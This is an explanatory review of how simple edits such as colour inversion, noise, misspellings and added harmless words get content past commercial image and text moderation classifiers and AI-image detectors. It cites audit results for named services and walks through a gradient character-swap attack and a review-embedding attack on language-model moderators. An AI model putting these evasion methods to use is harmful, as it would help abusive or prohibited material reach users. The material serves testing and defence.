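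For an attack that uses gradients, the tester should also try random changes of the same size. If these get as many pictures past the service, it is sensitive to any disturbance, and calculating a direction from the gradients added nothing. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random attempts per input and expect them to succeed less often than a white-box attack. For 940 pictures, that would mean 9.4 million queries, costing between $9,400 and $14,100 at the usual commercial prices. Testing one noisy copy per picture costs about a dollar, which is enough to compare average success but not to find the rare random pattern that works.

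A noise control should match how an attack's changes are spread across the picture as well as their total size. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, studied attacks with a limit on the total change, summed over all the values in the picture. An attacker can reach that limit with a few large changes or many small ones. When the researchers also limited each value's change to 32/255 or less, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the largest change typically fell by 80%. They also found that the per-value limit has to apply while the attack is running. Trimming the finished picture instead lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points, so a tester who did that could badly underestimate the attack.

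Alecci and colleagues limited the edits with adjustable strength by using a standard score that compares the structure of two pictures at several scales. This makes different edits more comparable and excludes pictures that the edit has ruined, but it can't replace human reviewers. Shirian and colleagues make the same point about two other similarity measures, and say that a better score isn't evidence that people can't see the change. People can also still recognise some pictures that score poorly, such as the colour negative.

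The tester should also apply the same edits to harmless pictures and count how many the service wrongly flags. If the service passes 980 harmless pictures at first and flags 80 of them after the edit, the error rate is 8.2%. That is close to the attack's 9.0% success rate, which suggests that the edit confuses the classifier in general rather than specifically hiding prohibited content. The same test can show whether a service has reduced the attack success rate to zero by flagging every black-and-white picture, including the many that people post for ordinary reasons.

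A detection rate doesn't measure how often a classifier flags harmless requests. In Waibl and colleagues' tests on text, Lakera Guard and GPT-5.2 caught almost the same share of harmful requests (89.6% and 89.5%), but Lakera Guard flagged 20.3% of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.2 flagged 0.3%.

### What official guidance asks for

The main official reference in the United States is the terminology guide that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST, whose current edition dates from March 2025. NIST (2025) calls for testing defences against strong *adaptive* attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. It also recommends measuring robustness together with accuracy and other qualities, since improving one can worsen another. The guide doesn't set a sample size or an acceptable success rate, and it deliberately doesn't cover how an organisation should act on the results. It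 describes findings in the field as "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods.

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for robustness only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of these systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. An ordinary upload filter isn't on the high-risk list, so its operator usually has no duty under this article to run the kind of test described here.

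The requirement doesn't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards first, and that these are still being developed.

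Article 15 specifies no test method or numerical threshold, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in the provisions and try to connect their legal terms to those used in machine learning research. Until the standards are ready, developers have to decide which edits to test and what success rate is low enough to call "appropriate".

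## How often do simple changes get past deployed image classifiers?

Few researchers have measured how commercial image filters respond to simple edits. Alecci and colleagues published the largest such audit in 2026. They tested three services and found that the share of flagged pictures that passed after an edit ranged from under 1% to nearly half, depending on the edit and the service. One of the services is part of a Google product in which other researchers had found a similar weakness nine years earlier.

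### An early test of Google's service

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, tested the demonstration page of a service that labels the contents of pictures. They added random black and white dots to 100 ImageNet photographs until none of the service's labels fitted the original, and succeeded with all 100. The service labelled one photograph of a teapot "biology". In other pictures with added dots, it failed to find faces or read text that a person could still make out.

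The same researchers then cleaned the noisy pictures with a standard filter and submitted them again. The service returned mostly the same labels as it had for the originals, so the noisy pictures still contained the information needed to label them. Google could have added such a filter without retraining its model.

Hosseini and colleagues warned that noise might also get inappropriate pictures past a filter, but they didn't test this. Cloud Vision, the product they studied, includes an explicit-content filter called SafeSearch, which Alecci and colleagues audited in 2026.

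### How the 2026 audit worked

Alecci and colleagues compared SafeSearch, Amazon Rekognition and OpenAI's omni-moderation on 1,000 pornographic images, because all three services cover pornography. They tested other kinds of images only on OpenAI's service, which is free.

They chose seven ordinary edits. Three are the fixed colour changes described earlier. The other four are two kinds of blur and two kinds of noise, which come in different strengths.

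An edit succeeded if a service flagged the original picture and passed the altered one. Only OpenAI's service gives a yes-or-no answer, so the researchers had to define "unsafe" for the other two. Amazon returns a list of labels, and the researchers counted any label as a flag. Google rates the likelihood of each type of content, and they counted the top two ratings as flags. A platform that set a stricter or looser cut-off would get different success rates from the same service.

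For blur and noise, the researchers counted only the strongest version of each picture that still met a minimum similarity score. Lowering that minimum allows more blur or noise, so the success rate rises.

### Results for the three services

The table gives the success rates for the colour edits and for one of the noise edits at a moderate similarity limit.

| Edit | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
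| Removing the colour | 1.77% | 1.12% | 4.17% |
| Inverting the colours | 43.97% | 6.29% | 8.11% |
| Rearranging the colour channels | 3.12% | 0.81% | 1.32% |
| Noise, with a moderate similarity limit | 45.53% | 31.68% | 30.37% |

The lowest rate is eight of the 985 pictures that Google first flagged, and the highest rate for a colour edit is 423 of Amazon's 962. The researchers counted any Amazon label as a flag, so Amazon must have returned no label for those 423 negatives, and a lenient cut-off can't explain the result.

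Amazon's classifier handled the other two colour edits about as well as its competitors did, so it doesn't seem to depend on colour in general. The paper doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that large image collections contain many black-and-white photographs but very few negatives, so a model may never have learned to recognise negatives. Developers can add negatives to the training images, and perhaps Google and OpenAI did.

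Adding noise worked more consistently, getting at least 30% of flagged pictures past each service. The gap between Google and OpenAI is small enough to be chance, but Amazon's rate is higher than chance would explain.

OpenAI's service passed 88 of the 1,000 pornographic pictures unedited, and inverting the colours got another 74 through. No single colour edit added as many as the 88 it had missed without one. Inversion had a much larger effect on Amazon's service, which missed 38 pictures unedited and another 423 after inversion.

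### Why one edit reached 100%

The paper also reports that one noise edit changed OpenAI's verdict on 100% of the pictures it had flagged, and that the two blurs changed 86% and 89%. Like the 99.56% given earlier for the other noise edit, these figures come from an experiment in which the researchers looked for the weakest version of each edit that would change a verdict, with no similarity limit.

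The 100% depends mainly on how strong the researchers made the noise, since enough noise destroys any photograph. Weaker noise might have given a lower rate, and stronger blurs might have brought those two edits closer to 100%. The 100% in the 2017 study has a similar weakness, because the researchers kept adding noise until they succeeded. They say people could still recognise the pictures, but they report no test of this.

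The experiment shows more about how much pictures differ in the strength of edit needed to change the classifier's verdict. A slight edit was enough for some, while others needed a much stronger one, and for many the verdict changed well before the maximum strength. But the researchers reported each strength as a share of the maximum they had tried, so the results don't show how damaged a picture looked when it got past the classifier.

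### Higher rates on other material

Alecci and colleagues then tried the edits on two broader collections, using only OpenAI's service. One was *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which contains real and AI-generated pictures in 11 categories of harm. The audit used three of them: sexual content, violence and self-harm. Meta published the other, Hateful Memes, to test whether models can combine a picture with the words printed on it.

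| | Pornographic pictures | UnsafeBench | Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures first flagged | 912 | 704 | 1,337 |
| Removing the colour | 4.17% | 16.34% | 13.61% |
| Inverting the colours | 8.11% | 34.66% | 21.47% |
| Rearranging the colour channels | 1.32% | 16.90% | 14.14% |

Against OpenAI's service, rearranging the channels succeeded about 13 times as often on UnsafeBench as on the pornographic pictures. A tester who had used only the pornographic pictures would have concluded that the service was almost immune to this edit.

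Part of the difference may come from borderline cases. The first collection is mostly obvious pornography, and OpenAI's service flagged 91% of it. The pictures in UnsafeBench are less clear-cut, and the people who labelled them agreed only moderately about which were unsafe. If a picture scores just above the cut-off, even a slight change can move it below. The noise and blur results fit this explanation, since many memes passed even under strict similarity limits, while few pornographic pictures did until the researchers allowed more damage.

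AI-generated pictures may also contribute. Qu and colleagues found that most of the classifiers they tested were less confident about such pictures and more vulnerable to adversarial attacks on them. The audit doesn't separate results for real and generated pictures, so it can't show whether generated pictures contributed.

Within UnsafeBench, the edits worked best on pictures of self-harm and usually worst on pictures of violence. That comparison averages all seven edits.

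The result for memes is harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's documentation, the service checks images for sexual content, violence and self-harm, but checks for hate and harassment only in text input. Alecci and colleagues therefore left unsupported categories out of their UnsafeBench test, but they used the whole meme collection. The 1,337 memes that the service flagged were presumably flagged for sexual content, violence or self-harm. The edits changed those verdicts, but this doesn't show how well the service detects a hateful combination of words and picture, or how easily an edit hides one.

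### Two missing controls

The paper doesn't report resubmitting the unaltered pictures, which matters mainly for the smallest success rates. If Google's service classified 1% of unaltered pictures differently the second time, that alone could account for the attacks' success rates of 0.81% and 1.12% against it. Such inconsistency could matter more for UnsafeBench and the memes if many of those pictures are borderline.

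The paper also doesn't report how often the services flag safe pictures, before or after an edit. Google's service flagged 98.5% of the unaltered pornographic pictures and resisted the colour edits best. It may be a better classifier, or it may flag pictures so readily that it also blocks many holiday photographs. A platform choosing between the services would need to know which of these is true.

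The researchers also do not report having people check the altered pictures. They rely on the similarity score and a few published examples to show that the content stayed recognisable. This matters little for the colour edits, which leave every outline in place, but it makes the results for noise and blur somewhat less certain.

### Detectors of AI-generated pictures

Companies also sell classifiers that estimate whether a picture is AI-generated. These classifiers must handle simple edits even when nobody is trying to evade them, because platforms shrink and compress uploads. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) created realistic test images by sending 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated pictures through eight messaging and social platforms, two to six times each.

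Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, tested two commercial detectors, Sightengine and Hive, on 1,000 pictures each. The fakes were photographs in which an AI model had replaced one area. The table shows the share of these fakes each detector caught.

| Version of the picture | Sightengine | Hive |
|---|---|---|
| No further edit | 86% | 83% |
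| Blur | 41% | 82% |
| A spot of light | 57% | 80% |
| JPEG compression | 68% | 78% |

Sightengine and Hive had almost the same detection rate on unedited images, but blur cut Sightengine's rate by more than half and barely affected Hive's. Compression was the least harmful edit for Sightengine and the most harmful for Hive, although Hive's rates under the three edits were close together. Test results for one company's detector therefore don't reliably predict how another's will perform.

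For someone trying to pass off a fake, the relevant result is the fall from 86% to 41% in the share of fakes Sightengine caught. Nebioglu and colleagues think the detectors largely handled these edits, because overall accuracy stayed at about 70% or higher for Sightengine and 88% or higher for Hive. But overall accuracy also includes the real photographs, nearly all of which Sightengine continued to classify correctly. A detector that recognises every real photograph and misses every fake still scores 50% on an evenly divided test.

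Detectors can also mistake real photographs for fakes. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested five commercial detectors on 15 authentic news photographs related to the Iran war. The detectors gave 10 wrong answers out of 75, or 13% (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). ScamAI called six photographs AI-generated, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes. ZeroGPT's chief executive said that resizing and compression can cause such errors. The test doesn't show whether they did here, because it didn't compare each photograph with an uncompressed original.

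The results for individual companies are very uncertain because they are based on only 15 photographs, but they show why counting only one kind of error is misleading. Sightengine made no mistakes on the real photographs, but it caught only five of the 15 that Blachez and colleagues had altered with AI to change their meaning.

### Does a foundation model make a filter more robust?

A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI says its moderation service is built on one, GPT-4o, which handles both text and pictures. Alecci and colleagues conclude that replacing an older classifier with such a service doesn't by itself provide reliable security.

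OpenAI's service uses a foundation model, yet one noise edit got 30% of flagged pictures past it at a moderate similarity limit. This example is enough to support the conclusion that a foundation model doesn't guarantee robustness.

The results don't show whether foundation models help. Amazon and Google don't disclose enough to establish what kind of model they use, so the audit has no known older classifier for comparison. OpenAI's service did worst of the three when the researchers removed the colour, but much better than Amazon's when they inverted it. Differences in training pictures or cut-offs could explain either result. A fair test would compare a foundation model with an older classifier on the same pictures, with both set to wrongly flag the same share of safe ones.

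Qu and colleagues came closer to such a test by comparing five conventional safety classifiers with three vision-language models, including GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model. The classifiers based on vision-language models resisted altered pictures better, although white-box attacks could still fool them. Classifiers trained from scratch, such as NudeNet, were the most vulnerable. But four of the five conventional classifiers also relied on CLIP, a large model already trained on pictures and their captions, so the added resistance may come from broad earlier training rather than from using a vision-language model.

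Evidence from AI-image detection is mixed. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language models, including GPT-5, on political pictures and videos from social media. Five edits, including compression, blur and rotation, changed most models' AUC (a measure of how well a model separates fakes from real pictures) by no more than about 5%. The AUC of specialised detectors from universities and government programmes changed more.

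This stability is only limited evidence of robustness. Several of the free models had an AUC close to 0.5 on the original pictures, no better than guessing, so they had little performance to lose. Lin and colleagues point out, in discussing the specialised detectors, that platforms had probably already compressed the material, so further compression may have changed little. AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. If an edit lowered every score by the same amount, AUC would stay the same, but many fakes could fall below a fixed cut-off and pass.

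In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) used a harder test and found much larger losses. They processed each picture in one to five ways, drawn from 35 that included blur, noise and repeated compression. Across 18 vision-language models, the median AUC fell from 0.625 to 0.538. The largest version of Qwen3-VL, an open model, led the smallest by about 0.10 on unprocessed pictures but by only 0.05 on processed ones.

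After processing, conventional detectors generally missed more fakes and wrongly flagged more real pictures. But the vision-language model in the error analysis missed fewer fakes, because it had become more inclined to call any picture AI-generated. A tester who counted only missed fakes would have concluded that processing improved the model, although it had become worse at telling real pictures from fakes.

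General models still performed at least as well as ready-made specialised detectors. The best general model scored 0.622 on the processed pictures, and the best ready-made detector scored 0.550 on the hardest processed set. Gushchin and colleagues then retrained specialised detectors on their own collection, adding simple edits such as blur and compression to the training pictures. The best of these scored 0.752, even though the test included kinds of processing absent from its training pictures. In this comparison, training on suitable pictures helped more than using a larger, more general model.

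## How do small edits fool text classifiers, and how often?

The smallest possible edit to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole character, whereas an attacker can brighten a pixel in an image by one level without anyone noticing. The fast gradient sign method in its original form doesn't work on text, because shifting a letter by a small fraction doesn't produce another letter.

The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. Changing "good" to "bad" alters one word but reverses a film review, so a classifier that changes its answer is right to do so. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes four limits that can replace the perturbation budget used for images. An attacker may have to preserve the meaning, keep the grammar correct, change only a few characters, or avoid making readers suspicious. Attacks differ in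 which limits they meet and how strictly, which strongly affects their success rates.

### Four kinds of edit

Character edits misspell a word, for example by swapping two letters or putting a dot in the middle. An attacker can also replace letters with look-alikes that have a different computer code, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a". Synonym swaps replace whole words. The remaining method adds harmless words around the original text without changing it.

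A small spam filter shows why such edits work. Suppose it starts every message at −1.0, adds 1.6 for "prize" and 0.9 for "claim", and flags any total above zero. A message with both words scores −1.0 + 1.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, so the filter flags it. If the spammer adds two words that are common in legitimate mail, which the filter weights at −0.7 and −0.9, the total falls to −0.1 and the message passes.

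Misspelling "prize" has the same effect. The filter has no weight for "przie", so it ignores the word, and the score is −1.0 + 0.9 = −0.1. A person can still read both messages as the same offer.

Developers could stop the first trick by giving harmless words no negative weight. But the filter would also flag a legitimate message from an insurer about a claim and a prize draw, because the harmless words could no longer offset the suspicious words "claim" and "prize".

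The effect of a misspelling depends on how the classifier processes text. A word-based classifier has a fixed vocabulary and typically treats every word outside it as the same "unknown word". A character-based classifier uses short runs of letters, many of which survive a misspelling. Language models split text into *tokens*, which may be whole words or parts of words, so a misspelled word reaches the model as an unusual series of fragments.

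### How attackers choose the edit

An attacker who can only query a classifier can delete one word at a time and see how far the score falls. In the toy filter, deleting "prize" lowers the score by 1.6 and deleting "claim" lowers it by 0.9, so the attacker starts with "prize". TextFooler, a widely used attack from 2019, ranks words this way and then tries synonyms for the most important ones until the label changes.

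Morris and colleagues compared this search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines the best ones. They tested both on film reviews, with the same rules for allowed synonyms. TextFooler's search succeeded on 91% of the texts with an average of 77 queries, and the genetic algorithm succeeded on 95% with an average of 3,226. *Lost in Moderation* lists a price of $0.40 per thousand calls for Microsoft's text service. At that price, TextFooler's search would cost about 3 cents per text and the genetic algorithm about $1.29.

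With access to the model's internals, an attacker can rank every possible swap using one gradient. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represent each character as a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the current symbol is 1 and the others are 0. Replacing symbol a with symbol b at position i therefore lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, and the loss changes by approximately

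gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a),

where gᵢ(a) and gᵢ(b) are the gradient's values for those two entries. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols allows 200 × 69 = 13,800 single swaps. Testing each would take 13,800 runs of the model, but one forward and one backward pass give an estimate for all of them.

This straight-line estimate is rough because a swap is a full jump from 0 to 1. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore recalculated the gradient after each edit and kept the ten most promising sequences of edits. This search fooled a classifier of news articles 98% of the time, typically by changing about 4% of the characters. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the predicted label from world news to science and technology.

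They also used a version that needs much less compute, which applies all the top-ranked swaps at once after a single backward pass. This is the closest text equivalent of the fast gradient sign method, and they likewise used it to generate examples for adversarial training. That training reduced the success rate of the full search from 98% to 69%, a substantial improvement, but an attacker who can run more steps can still fool the classifier easily.

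### Good words against spam filters

Spammers were adding harmless words to their messages long before these methods existed. In 2005, Lowd and Meek tested the technique in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, using two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Both filters added up word weights, as in the toy example. The naive Bayes filter based each weight on how much more often a word appeared in spam than in legitimate mail. The maximum entropy filter adjusted all its weights together to best separate the two kinds of mail.

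The researchers calculated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

| How the spammer chooses words | Average queries | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | 0 | Makes detection more likely | Makes detection more likely |
| Common English words | 0 | 898 | 845 |
| Words common in English but rare in spam | 0 | 112 | 149 |
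| Any words that help in tests | 3,083 and 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
| The most helpful words in tests | 61,982 and 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

Adding random words backfired because so many spammers already used them that the filters had learned to associate them with spam. The no-query figures for English words come from the most favourable of four collections of text. For words common in English but rare in spam, the best collection against one filter was the worst against the other, so a real spammer might have needed several hundred words.

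To test words, Lowd and Meek built a message that the filter only just classified as spam. They then added dictionary words one at a time and kept those that changed its classification to "legitimate". They considered 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate of the two on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam, yet nine well-chosen words were enough to fool it. It relied more heavily on a few strong indicators of honest mail, and a spammer who found them could exploit them. A developer who compared the filters only on unaltered mail would have chosen the one that was easier to attack this way.

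Retraining worked well against both attacks. When the researchers added up to 100 tested words per message, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63–87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. After retraining on altered messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attacks. But the training and test messages apparently used the same lists of good words. The experiment shows that a filter can learn to ignore a known list. This helps only if developers retrain the filter faster than spammers find new words.

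### Toxic comments and hate speech

Early tests of Google's Perspective service, which rates how toxic a comment is, showed that its scores depended heavily on single words. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) altered nine sample phrases from the service's website that had toxicity scores of 79–91%. Misspelling the insults, or adding dots or spaces inside them, lowered the scores to between 2% and 20%. For instance, doubling one letter in "idiot" cut a comment's score from 84% to 20%.

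These results don't give a success rate, because the researchers edited nine phrases by hand and kept trying until an edit worked. They found the service fairly resistant to random misspellings. But they noticed that an edit that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so an attacker could build a list of effective misspellings and reuse it.

The same reliance on words caused false alarms. When Hosseini and colleagues inserted "not" before the insults, as in "It's not stupid and wrong", the scores stayed between 65% and 84%.

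A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, repeated the edits on the same nine phrases, and only one still scored below 40%, the service's limit for "unlikely to be considered toxic". They then removed the spaces between words and added "love", which brought all nine below the limit. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that the service had not improved significantly since 2017, but the two findings may be compatible because it concerns negated phrases rather than the misspellings Gröndahl and colleagues tested.

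Gröndahl and colleagues also tested seven research models for detecting hate speech, using edits a simple script could make. The table gives results for one character-based and one word-based model, before and after adversarial training on each kind of edit. The F1 score combines the share of hate speech a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The models were trained on different sets of comments, so the drops in score are more informative than the scores themselves.

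| Edit to the hateful comments | Character-based | After adversarial training | Word-based | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Swapped letters | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Extra spaces inside words | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| No spaces between words | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Common English words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

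Removing the spaces defeated the word-based model because the whole comment became one unknown word. Adversarial training couldn't help, since each comment produced a different unknown word. The training worked best when the edit replaced letters with digits, because the digits always replace the same letters.

The character-based model held up better against nearly all of these edits, but Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that character-based models are especially sensitive to small changes. The attacks probably explain the difference, since a model can tolerate most typing errors and still fail on the worst ones. Gröndahl and colleagues chose their misspellings without looking at the model, while Ebrahimi and colleagues used their model's gradient to find the few characters that mattered most.

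Adding words makes both kinds of model perform worse, and Gröndahl and colleagues explain why this is a particular problem for hate speech. One hateful sentence makes a comment hateful however friendly the rest is, but a classifier that weighs all the evidence together lets friendly words offset hateful ones.

### Commercial services without any attack

Later services make some of the same mistakes even when nobody edits a text to evade them. *Lost in Moderation* tested five commercial services in 2024 with more than five million queries. One of its datasets, ToxiGen, contains machine-generated sentences that mostly express hatred indirectly, without slurs. OpenAI's service missed 33% of the hateful sentences, Google's 36%, Amazon's 52%, Microsoft's 64% and Perspective 75%.

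The services missed between 2% and 28% of the comments in a collection of longer, openly hateful ones. Avoiding slurs can therefore help a writer evade detection more than many careful edits do, although it also makes the message less explicit.

Perspective's 75% miss rate seems to come partly from the cut-off. Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless sentences, and its AUC was 0.83, which means it usually scored hateful sentences higher than harmless ones. A platform with a lower cut-off would catch more hateful sentences but also flag more harmless ones. Google's text service missed fewer hateful sentences than Perspective but wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless ones.

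The researchers also estimated how much each word contributed to the wrong answers. Words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" pushed hateful sentences towards being labelled harmless, as good words had done with spam in the spam filters. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" pushed harmless sentences towards being labelled hateful.

Two of the researchers sorted a sample of missed hate speech by apparent cause. Unusual spelling accounted for at most 3% of the sampled misses for any service, compared with 19–28% for indirect wording. Machine-generated sentences probably contain few misspellings, so the services had little opportunity to fail in that way, and the low figure doesn't show that misspellings no longer fool classifiers.

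### Classifiers built on language models

Many newer classifiers are general language models. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) explains that a developer can use one without training it for the task, by giving it instructions and a text, then converting its written answer into a label. The training data for these models probably includes many misspellings from ordinary writing, which should make simple edits less effective.

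*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) tested three established attacks on 13 moderation systems, using 249 short harmful texts. Two of the attacks mainly misspell words, and the third uses look-alike letters. Depending on the system and the attack, the share of altered texts that passed ranged from 5% (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) to 63% (ShieldGemma 2B, a small open model).

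These figures include texts that a system missed before any edit, so they aren't attack success rates as defined earlier. The next table compares them with the share of unaltered texts each system missed. Yang and colleagues report that share separately for five categories of harm, so the table gives the lowest and highest values.

| System | Missed before editing, by category | Missed after the established attacks |
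|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0–8% | 5–8% |
| GPT-4o | 0–11% | 8–10% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 3–22% | 18–19% |
| Enkrypt AI | 3–35% | 25–27% |
| Perspective | 6–38% | 32–33% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25–55% | 38% |

In every row, the result after editing falls within the range of results before editing. The edits probably made GPT-4o miss more, since it had missed about 5% or less in four of the five categories. They may have made no difference to ShieldGemma 9B. Perspective was already missing much of this material, so the last column alone doesn't show that misspellings defeat a third of its checks.

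Yang and colleagues' own attack was far more effective. It spreads the words of a short harmful message through a positive customer review and makes them stand out visually. People notice the emphasised words and join them together, while the classifier processes the whole passage in order, and most of it is praise. With a single attempt, no system detected more than 17% of the altered texts in any category, and GPT-4o missed over 95%. With three attempts, detection fell below 1%.

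This is partly the old good-word attack. Mixing the harmful message into the review, without any visual emphasis, got about 70% of the texts past Perspective. The large language models tested resisted misspellings fairly well, but not large amounts of harmless text.

In the single-attempt version, 92% of participants recognised the harmful content. People who saw only harmless texts in the same kind of survey reported harmful content about 3% of the time, so the participants weren't simply guessing. But, as in Yuan and colleagues' phishing study, they knew what to look for, so a smaller share of people would probably recognise the content on a real platform.

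Detectors of AI-written text can miss even unedited text. *Which LLMs are Difficult to Detect?* (2024) trained detectors on text from different families of language models. Detectors trained on text from OpenAI's models detected other text from those models very well, with an average AUC of 0.976. But text from the Llama and GLM families was relatively hard to detect unless the training data included text from the same family. A writer may therefore be able to evade a detector by using a model from a family missing from the detector's training data.

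### Does the altered text still mean the same thing?

Many published success rates for synonym-swap attacks include edits that changed the text's meaning. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a review to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. The attack counted as a success, but many readers would also call the edited review negative.

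The researchers asked people whether such edits preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those from the earlier genetic attack averaged 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that the researchers thought a valid attack should reach. In half of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker found more errors than in the originals.

They then tightened TextFooler's rules until people generally agreed that the edits preserved the meaning, and added the grammar checker. Across five collections of text, the success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Switching to a genetic search, which needs much more computation, raised it only from 10.6% to 12.0% on film reviews. Similarly, when Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted their gradient method to whole words, with strict limits on meaning, it worked on only 2% of the texts.

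Nearly all of the fall in the success rate came from the rules about meaning. Removing the grammar checker raised the rate by less than two percentage points, but removing the rule that a replacement word must be a close synonym returned it to 53–87%. Most of the original successes therefore depended on replacement words that weren't really synonyms.

The 5–15% figure may underestimate what a careful attacker can do. The rules use automatic similarity scores, which can reject good substitutes as well as bad ones. The search also considers only single-word replacements, while a person or a language model could rewrite the whole sentence. Morris and colleagues say their limits aren't right for every situation.

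A larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), found a smaller problem because it asked people only whether reviews were positive or negative. Its 378 participants read reviews, including some altered by nine word-swap attacks. They gave 72% of the altered reviews the original label, compared with 89% of the unaltered ones. The swaps therefore account for about 17 percentage points of the errors, and the rest would probably have occurred anyway.

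For two of the attacks, readers agreed with the original label only 55% of the time, which is close to chance. For TextFooler, they agreed 86% of the time, not significantly less than for unaltered reviews. A review can lose much of its exact meaning and still be recognisably positive, so this result need not conflict with the low ratings from Morris and colleagues' participants. An attack on a sentiment classifier needs to preserve only the overall judgement, while a message with instructions or a web address has to preserve the details.

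Readers also thought a computer had altered 60% of the attacked reviews, compared with 21% of the originals. They were most suspicious of reviews whose meaning was unclear.

Misspellings, by contrast, leave the meaning almost intact, but they are easy to see and a spelling checker can often reverse them. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' test, people sorted 87.5% of the original news articles correctly and 85.7% of the altered ones. When Gröndahl and colleagues ran a spelling checker on the comments with swapped letters, the word-based model's F1 score recovered from 0.40 to 0.67.

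How much these objections matter depends on what the attacker wants from the reader. Someone who sends abuse needs the victim to understand it but has no reason to hide the editing, so a strange layout or an obvious misspelling doesn't matter. Fake news, the example Dyrmishi and colleagues give, has to remain false and look as if a person wrote it. A phisher needs the victim's trust, and typing errors made phishing pages much easier to recognise in the study described earlier. A student who wants an essay to pass as human work has the hardest task, because a teacher will read every sentence and a single odd phrase like "sappy motorbike" could give it away.

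## Does fooling one classifier defeat the whole system?

In most of the tests described so far, researchers sent an altered item straight to a classifier and read its output. Besides using a classifier, a platform may consider the sender's reputation, limit how fast an account can post, compare uploads with a list of known prohibited material, run other models, and send doubtful cases to human reviewers.

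Alecci and colleagues recommend using commercial moderation services only as one part of such a layered system. They note that OpenAI's free service appeals to small developers with no moderation infrastructure of their own. On those developers' sites, a picture that fools the classifier may face no other check.

### Facebook's four layers

Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, described Facebook's defence against spam in their 2023 paper. Their example is a spammer who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link. At Facebook, the models that examine content are the last of four layers, whereas most research papers assume that a single classifier examines the picture and that the spammer sees its verdict.

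Facebook's first layer, *automation*, detects scripts and bots regardless of what they post. It also obstructs query attacks, which send many submissions in a short time. The *access* layer checks whether the sender legitimately obtained permission to post, because most malicious activity comes from fake or hijacked accounts. The *activity* layer checks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast or contacting people in an abnormal pattern. Only the *application* layer judges the content itself, using deep-learning models like the nudity and hate-speech detectors that researchers usually attack. Apruzzese and colleagues report in their slides that few events reach this layer.

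The activity layer works because a single spam post earns almost nothing, so a spammer has to post far more than an ordinary user. A patient spammer who imitates normal behaviour can get past it, but Apruzzese and colleagues think Facebook can accept that, because such attacks take a lot of effort and earn little.

This reasoning doesn't cover someone who wants to post one abusive picture of someone else. If they use a genuine account and post at a normal speed, the first three layers have nothing suspicious to detect. The content classifier is then nearly the whole defence, and a simple edit that fools it may be enough to get the picture posted.

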